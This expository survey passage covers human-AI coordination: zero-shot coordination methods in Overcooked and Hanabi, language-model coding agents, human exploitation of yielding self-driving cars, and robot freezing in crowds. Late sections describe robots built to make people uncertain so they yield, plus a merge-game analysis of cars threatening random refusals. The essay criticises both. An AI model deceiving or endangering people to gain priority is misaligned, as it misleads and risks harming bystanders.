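The level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points without any conventions. The two columns on the right also show that agents can work very well with each other and still be poor partners for an imitation of a human player. Other-Play agents lost only about two points when paired with separately trained Other-Play agents, but did far worse with the imitation.

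Off-Belief Learning also stops an agent from picking up a convention during a game, as both Hu and colleagues and Hayler and colleagues point out. Suppose Alice, a human, turns on the light for a cat five times in a row, and Bob learns each time that it was a cat. A human Bob would guess "cat" the sixth time, but an agent that treats her moves as random would still decline to guess.

### Fictitious Co-Play and half-trained partners

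In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to prepare an agent for many different conventions, using a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play in the Overcooked kitchens and saved three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final reward, and one from the end. They then trained a new agent with these 96 partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adjust to them.

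Partners from separate training runs had different conventions, and the saved versions had different levels of skill. To test whether the unskilled partners mattered, the researchers trained another agent with only the finished versions. The table gives the average number of soups served.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
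| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with unskilled partners made a large difference. Human players spent much of the game standing still, as untrained partners do but fully trained ones rarely do. An agent that has practiced only with experts hasn't learned what to do when someone stands in its way.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soups on average than teams with any other agent, and people preferred it as a partner. One participant said that other agents "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way." The Fictitious Co-Play agent also outperformed an agent trained with an imitation of human players. But that imitation was based on half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so the result is weak evidence about how well an agent trained with plenty of human data would do.

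At a merge, the mix of partners determines what the agent learns. If half the partners follow "left goes" and half follow "right goes", the other car goes half the time. Going is then worth −48.5 and yielding 0.5, so the agent learns to yield unless it has time to find out which rule its partner follows. If 98% of the partners follow "left goes", going from the left is worth 0.94 and yielding 0.02, so the agent learns to go. The mix is therefore an implicit model of humans, and a designer who chooses the wrong mix makes the same mistake as one whose model is wrong about how often people yield.

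Training runs that differ only in their random starting point may not supply enough variety either. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested several methods on a task in which four agents must head for four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their copies but only 236 with separately trained ones. Kang and colleagues instead penalized practice partners for approaching certain positions, which forced them to find other ways to do the task. Agents that practiced with these partners scored 982 with copies and 957 with separately trained agents.

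### Partners with their own preferences

The partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool all want the same thing, even if some are bad at getting it, but real people may want different things. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where cooks could make onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes were farther away, so every partner in the pool learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to her pot, which made the soup worthless.

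Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each practice partner a secret reward of its own:

secret reward = w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + w₃ × (soups served) + …

The researchers choose the weights at random. One partner may love tomatoes, and another may avoid onions or care little about serving soup. Each partner maximizes its secret reward while the agent it trains with maximizes the ordinary score. The researchers then keep the partners that behave most differently, add some ordinary ones, and train the final agent with the whole group. They also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some secret reward would lead to it. (The proof doesn't cover people who adapt as they play.)

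| | Three earlier methods | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a program that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 to 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Wrong ingredients added to a person's tomato soup, per game | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes correctly added to it, per game | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score with people who preferred onions | 325 to 344 | 340 |

The last three rows come from a study in which 60 people played across five kitchens. Allowing for unusual preferences did not lower the new agent's scores when people had the usual one. In the simplest kitchens, where there was less to disagree about, the new agent scored no better than the others.

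The designer still has to decide which events can have a weight. If a person cares about something that isn't on the list, such as keeping the counters clear, no choice of weights will produce a partner like her. Milli and colleagues' robots had the same problem when their models left out something a person cared about.

Yu and colleagues' final agent also tries to maximize the ordinary score rather than give the person what she wants. It helps her make tomato soup because tomato soup earns points. If she wanted something that earned no points, the agent would learn to work around her. Strouse and colleagues say their own method doesn't guarantee that the agent will act in line with its partner's preferences or welfare.

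### Unfamiliar situations and real disagreements

By 2025, researchers had used Overcooked for years to test whether agents could cooperate with strangers. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argued that it mostly tested whether agents could handle situations they had not seen in training. They illustrated this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button can light an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, and the game picks odd or even according to the animal, so Bob can identify the animal whichever button she presses. But self-play agents failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random never failed.

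To see how much of the trouble in Overcooked had this cause, they trained ten agents by self-play and repeatedly paired them up to record the situations that resulted. They then started the agents' practice games from those situations. The agents still practiced only with their own copies, so they couldn't agree on any conventions with one another. These are the scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with new partners:

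| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: copies | Ordinary self-play: new partners | Varied starts: copies | Varied starts: new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Much of the gap disappeared even though the agents had learned nothing about their partners. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, and that explanation probably also accounts for some of Fictitious Co-Play's success. But the new partners in this experiment were other agents, and people may disagree with an agent in ways those agents didn't disagree with one another.

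Varied practice is enough when an agent freezes in an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't help when two partners both understand the situation and follow different rules. Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens where that happens. The cooks see only what is near them, and one may know the recipe when the other doesn't. Some kitchens extend the cat-and-dog problem over many orders. In others, no fixed strategy works with every partner, so the cooks have to form a convention while they play.

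All the existing methods struggled with unfamiliar partners. Across six of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 145 to 195 with copies of themselves. With separately trained partners, Other-Play agents scored between −11 and 62, and Fictitious Co-Play agents between 1 and 46. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed fundamentally new methods for adapting to a partner during play.

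### Language models in minimal games

Language models at first seemed an unlikely solution. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported the clash between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 over the meaning of a light. They tested models on nine small games, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed often in seven of them. Rewording the cat-and-dog game without changing its payoffs, for example by calling the signals red and blue or translating the rules into German, changed how several models played. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy in the original version but used it less after the translation.

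Models did even worse when they had to write a program to play the game. Some programs paired "cat" with "light on" because the model put both first in alphabetical order. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired "cat" with "light off". Alphabetical order is also a poor basis for agreement because it varies by language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The models were good partners in a game where players had to connect hints with cards by their meaning. When they chose their own moves, they matched human scores and used the same strategies as people. Knowing ordinary language gave them common ground with strangers that agents trained from scratch lack. That knowledge can also mislead them. When one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest and another had a big red arrow pointing at it, different programs chose different levers.

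Hayler and colleagues propose a short set of principles that developers could agree to include in their agents' instructions. Their handwritten version rules out any signal or division of roles that an agent could swap for an equivalent one, which is roughly Other-Play in words. It reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious, so they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have built a convention with their partner. The researchers prefer this caution to relying on a code the partner may not share.

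They also had a language model search for better principles, and it found a shorter version that worked better for Grok. It begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations." This is good advice for dealing with people, too. For example, a car that slows down well before a merge is safe whether the other driver takes this as an invitation or as hesitation.

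### Coding agents that test their own programs

In a paper dated November 30, 2026, Chirra and colleagues found that newer language models could write programs that worked well together without such principles. Each model had two hours to write a program and revise it after test games with a copy. The researchers instructed it to aim for a high score with partners that other agents had written independently, but it never saw those partners. It had no internet access and couldn't read the game's source code. They ran this six times per model, with differently worded instructions, then paired programs from different runs.

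Here are the results for two of the OvercookedV2 kitchens. The first requires a signal that a stranger can understand, and the second requires a convention formed during play.

| Method | Signal kitchen: copies | Signal kitchen: separate runs | Convention kitchen: copies | Convention kitchen: separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 175 | −11 |
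| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 | 95 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 139 | 130 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 | 231 | 218 |

In the signal kitchen, the programs scored slightly lower with copies of themselves than self-play agents did, but their scores barely dropped with new partners. They beat every earlier method across separate runs in all six kitchens. Programs written by different models also worked together, and the best results came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Some programs signaled which convention they would use, detected when the partner departed from it, and switched to another.

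Prior knowledge of the benchmark doesn't seem to explain much of this. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and no model could reconstruct one exactly. The models also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

The instructions mattered a great deal. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked models to get the highest score with copies of themselves, the more capable models scored higher with their copies but had a larger gap between those scores and their scores across separate runs. More capable models are evidently better at both inventing and avoiding private conventions. A company that judges its agents by how well they work together could therefore make them worse partners for everybody else, even if the underlying model can cooperate with strangers.

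In some Hanabi runs, the researchers measured the effect of written human conventions by giving the models a description of the H-Group's beginner conventions, which many human players use. They then tested the programs with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-Group conventions. The hybrids in the last row are neural networks trained by self-play, with an extra penalty for departing from the moves GPT-6 Astra's program would have made.

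| Method | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, with conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

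The description helped a lot with the bot that follows those conventions. It made little difference with the bots trained on human games, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower with them. Knowing one group's rules doesn't make an agent a better partner for people in general. The hybrid results are encouraging because they suggest that self-play doesn't have to produce strange conventions if something steers it toward human ones.

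### Why the two November papers disagree

Hayler and colleagues' program-writing agents used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and had to write each program in one pass. Chirra and colleagues used newer models that could test and revise their programs. In Chirra and colleagues' comparisons, weaker models scored lower, and repeated revision appeared essential for consistently good results across runs.

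The newer models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol played the cat-and-dog game less safely than GPT-5.2 when it chose its own moves, yet programs it wrote for Chirra and colleagues scored between 129 and 202 across separate runs in OvercookedV2. A model that risks using a private code when choosing a move on the spot may still write a sound program if it can test the program first.

Testing a program with a copy of itself can show where it gets stuck, which was much of the trouble in the original Overcooked, but it can't show that a convention is private, because the copy shares it. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program against, a small-scale version of Fictitious Co-Play. The comparison between the papers is imperfect because Chirra and colleagues tested kitchens and card games rather than the cat-and-dog game.

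More importantly for the treatment of people, Chirra and colleagues tested their programs only with other programs. They compared the programs' scores with people's in Yokai, another cooperative card game, but no person played with a program. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 across separate runs, and pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Separately written programs may work well together partly because the models that wrote them learned from much of the same text. People share some of that knowledge, but a program might rely on knowledge they lack or move too quickly for them to follow. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in the real world.

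The experiments also leave out the conflict in the merge game. In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players receive the same score, so a better partner for the person is also better for the agent. At a merge, both sides would rather go first. "Whoever arrived first goes" and "the self-driving car always goes" are both easy rules for a stranger to follow, but under the second, a human driver who understands the rule still gets the worse outcome every time.

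## Do people take advantage once they know how an agent behaves?

People can learn that a self-driving car always yields as easily as they can learn that it always goes, and if it always yields, they can go first at every merge. Those who favor assertive agents assume that people will exploit this until the agent can't do its job, while those who favor giving way assume that most people won't, or that it does little harm if they do.

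### Stepping out in front of a careful car

Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at UC Santa Cruz, used game theory to analyze the problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. He compares crossing a street without a traffic light to playing Chicken. A pedestrian who steps out saves time but might get hurt. Drivers nearly always stop, but she hesitates because this one could be drunk, distracted or a sociopath.

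UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* explains that a pedestrian who is sure a self-driving car will stop can walk into the street and make it stop. Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving along a road full of unsupervised five-year-olds. He thinks the resulting delays could discourage people from adopting self-driving cars.

He partly welcomes the result, though, because it could help cities move toward neighborhoods built for walking. Planners could fight it by removing crosswalks, fencing off sidewalks and cracking down on jaywalkers. Or they could give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of shopping districts.

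A pedestrian can rely on a self-driving car's caution without exploiting it. At a marked crosswalk the car generally has to wait anyway, so a pedestrian who steps out without fear gets only what she is legally entitled to. She does exploit the car's caution if she walks out in the middle of a block because she knows it will brake, since she delays a passenger who had the right of way. Whether one party takes something the other is entitled to also separates influence from exploitation when an agent tries to change how a person behaves.

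### How often an agent would have to refuse

Suppose an agent in the merge game refuses to yield with probability r, whatever the person does. The payoffs are symmetrical, so she faces the same calculation the agent did earlier. Going is worth 3 − 103r to her and waiting is worth r, so waiting is better for her once r exceeds 3/104, or about 2.9%. An agent could therefore yield 97 times out of 100 and still give a self-interested driver a reason to wait.

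The more she has to lose, the rarer the refusals can be. If a crash costs her L, the threshold is 3/(4 + L).

| Her loss in a crash | Refusal rate at which going stops paying |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Pedestrians may be wary of human drivers because there is a small risk that a driver will hit them by mistake, even though drivers hardly ever run anyone down on purpose. To reproduce that risk in a self-driving car, an engineer would have to program the car to occasionally hit someone it could have avoided.

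The threat would do no damage if everybody knew about it and responded to it, but some people won't. Suppose 5% of drivers go anyway, because they haven't noticed the car or don't believe it would refuse to yield, and the car refuses 3% of the time. The car and the driver would then crash in 0.15% of merges, or about one in 667. A car that merges 20 times a day would hit somebody about once a month.

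Random refusals don't get the agent through the merge quickly, either. If they scare the driver into waiting, the agent still yields 97% of the time, so both cars usually sit there. The agent does better to watch her first, go if she waits, and refuse at random only if she goes. Waiting is then worth 1 to her, and the refusal rate above which she does better to wait falls to 2/103, or about 1.9%. But when the threat works, she gets 1 instead of the 3 she would have had from a car that always yields, and the agent gets 3 instead of 1, so their joint payoff is unchanged.

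The agent's threat to refuse must also be credible. Once she has gone, the agent gets 1 by yielding and −100 by refusing, so an agent that decides afresh at each merge will always yield. The threat works only if the designer has made refusal automatic and people know it.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo car

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looks for signs that drivers already take advantage of careful cars. It uses recordings from the cars of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Each recording lasts about nine seconds and tracks the surrounding vehicles, so the researchers could compare cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car with cut-ins ahead of human drivers nearby. The 25,906 recordings contained 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 3,172 ahead of human drivers.

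The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 meters in front of human drivers. But the smallest gaps were less common in front of the Waymo car.

| Gap | Cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car | Cut-ins ahead of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The difference is modest. In a random pair with one cut-in of each kind, the cut-in ahead of the Waymo car has the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

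Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were also traveling faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7. To check whether speed explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. The medians were then 7.51 and 9.25 meters, so most of the difference remained. This check did not match the speed of the car cutting in, and it could not fully rule out differences in traffic density.

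Alhuraish and colleagues give two possible explanations. Drivers may be exploiting the car, because they know it won't speed up to close the gap or honk at them. Or they may correctly believe that it brakes reliably, so that a shorter gap in front of it is no more dangerous than a longer gap in front of a human driver. At 50 km/h, a car covers 2 meters in about a seventh of a second. If a Waymo car reacts that much sooner than a human driver, other drivers can leave 2 meters less in front of it at the same risk.

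Alhuraish and colleagues see support for exploitation in the speed difference between the car cutting in and the car behind it, which was 6.9 km/h for cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3.8 km/h for the others. They describe this as drivers approaching the Waymo car at a higher closing speed. The paper is inconsistent about which car was faster, but its formula subtracts the speed of the car behind from the speed of the car cutting in. By that formula, a positive figure means the gap was growing, which makes a short gap safer. The shortage of gaps under 5 meters also fits poorly with the idea that drivers will cut in however they like when the other car won't retaliate, although the researchers suggest that the Waymo car's own braking may prevent some of those gaps.

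There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. It reports a median of 12.1 meters for the smallest separation during lane changes ahead of the Waymo car, which can't be right if the gap at entry was 7.58 meters. The Waymo car also leaves more room in front of it than most drivers do, which may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have moved over. We can't tell from the counts whether people cut in front of Waymo cars more often than in front of human drivers, because each recording contains one Waymo car and many other vehicles. The dataset also dates from 2021, before Waymo made its cars more assertive.

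Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars keep an extra buffer of at least 2 meters. But if drivers cut in because the gap is larger, the buffer would lead to more cut-ins.

### Games played for money

Experiments can separate motives that traffic recordings can't. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play short games for small sums with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as human players did, and each person played only once.

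In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect (act selfishly), but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Participants also played Chicken, which the merge game resembles.

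| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but cooperated less in return. The Trust result is the most relevant to a car that yields, because the second player already knew that her partner had cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing but also earns fewer points herself. People cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with humans in that game, which shows that they weren't simply trying to beat a machine.

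Players felt guilty about exploiting a human but not about exploiting the AI. That may be reasonable, since a program has no use for the points, but a self-driving car often has a passenger, who loses time whenever somebody takes advantage of the car. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if nobody lets self-driving cars into traffic, "they will create their own traffic jams on the side".

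Later experiments complicate this picture. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and found almost equal cooperation with partners labeled human (52%) and AI (49%), but the reasons for defecting differed. Of the choices to defect against an AI, 40.6% came from people who expected it to cooperate, compared with 29.5% against a human. People therefore exploited their partner in about 21% of all choices with an AI and 14% with a human. They were slightly less likely to defect against an AI out of distrust, which is why the cooperation rates were so close.

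Exploitation also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Second players in the Trust game returned an AI's cooperation 56% of the time and a human's 66% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two rates were almost identical. Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. A company that tests a self-driving car that yields to others in Tokyo could therefore misjudge how drivers in Phoenix will treat it.

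Even in Japan, people don't always treat machines kindly. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, studied a robot in a shopping mall where children persistently blocked its path, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. They combined a statistical model of when this happened with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. This reduced the abuse in tests at the mall. Some of the children were probably playing rather than trying to gain anything, so a threat that deters a driver in a hurry might only have made the game more fun for them.

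### When the group matters more than the label

In traffic, people usually deal with many others at once. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three humans and one bot labeled either "human" or "AI". In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.375 of each token she contributed. Each player therefore earned the most by giving nothing, even though the group as a whole earned the most when everyone gave everything.

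Labelling a group member as "AI" made almost no difference to how much people contributed. Average contributions to groups with an "AI" member were within 5 tokens of contributions to the other groups. People gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round. Whether the bot always gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing also made little difference.

However, players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done or take advantage of it in particular. A driver, by contrast, can see which car is braking for her. The experiment suggests that people don't abandon their usual habits just because a machine has joined the group, but it provides little evidence about what they do when they can see that one machine is easier to take advantage of.

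### A partner that hits back

An agent can cooperate without tolerating everything. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

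Without chatting, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another human than with the AI, but this gap had mostly faded by the last few games.

GPT-5.2 usually started by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did. Its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns an average of 150 (five rounds at 30), while defecting throughout earns 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting throughout would earn 185 (five rounds at 37).

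So people can know that a machine is cooperative and still treat it well, at least if it also responds to bad treatment. Chat mattered too. Without it, people cooperated far less, even though GPT-5.2 was about as cooperative as before. Earlier research was less encouraging. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were bots.

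A self-driving car at a merge can't easily use this strategy. It has no time to talk to the other driver and will probably never meet them again, so any punishment would fall on somebody else. A fleet could record license plates and treat rude drivers less generously, but few people would want a taxi company to police the roads. The strategy suits a coding assistant or a negotiating agent that deals with the same person repeatedly.

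### Drivers who learn to resist

People also adapt to assertive agents. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a car that was rewarded for avoiding collisions and for slowing the human driver down. The car used leader-follower planning, choosing its moves by predicting the driver's best reply. Each participant met it 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, choosing whether to yield or pass, and ten drove in a simulator.

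At first, participants yielded to the car, but by the end those online yielded less often and those in the simulator got farther along the road. They had practiced before the test until they could drive expertly, so they weren't just getting better at the controls. At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

These drivers were finding ways around a car that was trying to hold them up, rather than exploiting it. But the result is evidence that assertiveness doesn't solve the problem of people learning an agent's habits. The planner was designed on the assumption that a driver would always react to the same move in the same way, but people learned to anticipate the move when the car kept repeating it.

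The researchers' remedy is for the robot to plan for how its actions will change the person's future behavior as well as her next move. In one version, the robot tries to keep her from working out what it wants. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give the simplest account of this:

reward = usual reward + λ × H(her belief)

H is again entropy. Sadigh and colleagues' probing car received a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver, whereas this robot receives one for making her more uncertain about whether it is trying to avoid a collision.

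In one experiment, eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path. The ordinary drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between backing off early and late. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing off, because people let it go first more often.

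In a later simulator study, 20 people drove alongside a car that used the fuller version of the method, meeting it 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. It slowed them down more than the ordinary planner did, and more than the same planner with random noise added to its movements. People found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. There were also fewer collisions at the intersection than with either alternative.

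This is a milder form of the random refusal in the merge game. A person who is 97.1% sure that the agent will yield has only about 0.19 bits of uncertainty, but that is enough to make going a bad bet. A robot that maximizes the person's uncertainty aims for a full bit, leaving them with no idea whether it will yield. The drone always backed off in the end, so people who met it for months rather than 25 times might learn that it was bluffing.

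This remedy is poor for an agent among strangers, even if it lasts. It deliberately makes the agent as hard to predict as the person is, and the uncertainty doesn't warn people who aren't paying attention, because they don't notice it. The 2022 paper acknowledges that such robots may "mislead" people. A robot that gains priority this way exploits them under the standard set out earlier, because it gets the larger share through a false signal.

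### Cars that yield, refuse or respond

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment that compared yielding and assertive self-driving cars. Fifty licensed drivers in New York used a virtual-reality simulator to cross an intersection with yield signs, where a self-driving car arrived at about the same time. One kind of car always yielded before proceeding, another never yielded, and a third decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

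The trial counts show how often the person crossed first.

| Car | When she had the right of way | When the car had it | When it was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 81% | 72% | 73% |
| Never yields | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Responds to the driver | 69% | 45% | 60% |

With the car that always yielded, people usually went first even when it wasn't their turn. Calling this exploitation would be harsh, because the car had stopped and in effect offered them its turn. People still let this car go first in about a quarter of all its trials. The car that never yielded went first in 70 of the 74 trials where the person had the right of way, so it did far more to override the rules than the people did.

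Right of way made the most difference with the responsive car. People went first 24 percentage points more often when it was their turn than when it was the car's, compared with 9 points for the yielding car and 1 for the refusing car. The counts don't show whether people changed their behavior as they got to know each car, so we can't tell from them whether the responsive car would avoid being exploited for longer than the others. The responsive car also based its judgment on data about human drivers at intersections, and an agent won't have such data for every kind of person it meets.

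## What caution costs and who pays for it

Caution can be a serious burden even when nobody takes advantage of it, and the burden often falls on people the caution doesn't protect. A car that hesitates delays its passenger and everyone behind it, and a robot that waits for a clear path through a crowd may never move.

### Why a careful robot freezes

The freezing robot problem can keep a self-driving car from ever merging, and it also affects robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies why a robot in a busy crowd stops or takes a needless detour even though a way through usually exists.

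One cause is that the robot's predictions spread out as it looks further ahead. Suppose three people are walking toward a robot in a hall 6 meters wide. Each is half a meter across and might drift left or right at up to 0.3 meters per second. One second ahead, the robot has to avoid a strip 1.1 meters wide for each person, which leaves plenty of room. Three seconds ahead, each strip is 2.3 meters wide, and together they can cover the whole hall.

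Several research groups tried to fix this with better predictions, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect prediction of each person wouldn't be enough. If four friends are walking shoulder to shoulder, a robot that predicts exactly where each of them will step finds no gap. It doesn't take into account that they would move apart to let it through, as people in crowds constantly do for each other.

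Trautman's solution was to predict everybody's path together, including the robot's:

probability of a set of paths ∝ (probability of each path alone, multiplied together) × (1 − α exp(−d/2h²) for every pair at every moment, multiplied together)

Here d is the distance between two walkers, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly the margin applies. The second part gives a low probability to any set of paths in which two walkers come too close. The robot finds the most probable set, takes the next step on its own path in that set, and repeats the calculation.

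Suppose the robot and a woman are heading straight for each other and need 1 meter of sideways room, and the relative probability of either one sidestepping x meters is exp(−8x²). If the robot makes the whole sidestep, the combined relative probability of their moves is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. If each moves half a meter, it is exp(−2) × exp(−2), or about 0.018, which is 55 times as high. The robot therefore moves half a meter and expects her to do the same. This mildly influences her, and it fails if she doesn't notice the robot, for example because she is looking at her phone.

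### Lunchtime in the cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot had to travel 6 meters between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. If the robot came within a meter of somebody and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

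| What steered the robot | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignored people's reactions | 126 | 63% |
| Planner that expected people to make room | 89 | 28% |
| The same, with guesses about where people were going | 108 | 19% |
| A person with a remote control | 85 | 0% |

The planner that ignored people's reactions had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd. Its caution made it less safe, because it crept along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions. A simpler program that drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed likely was always safe, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square meter.

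The comparison somewhat overstates the best planner's safety, because more of its runs took place in sparse crowds. With the same mix of crowds as the planner that ignored reactions, it would have been unsafe in roughly a third of its runs, which is still only half the other planner's rate. Neither planner was safe when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

Recent robots do better, though people may still have to make room for them. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that moves with the flow of the crowd. In 20 trials in a science museum on a busy holiday, it often had to get past ten people, and the researchers saw no significant collisions or freezing. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze, but its designers concluded that they couldn't prevent freezing entirely without human cooperation.

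Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot to cross a space 3 meters square with 11 to 16 people in it, then tested it with up to 21. They penalized it for coming close to people but reduced the penalty as the crowd thickened, so that it would keep heading for its goal. With 21 people, the robot froze less than 1% of the time and finished 86% of its trips without a collision, compared with 75% for ORCA, an older method based on geometry. The new robot saved time, but since it nearly always reached its goal, it must have bumped into a simulated pedestrian on about one trip in eight.

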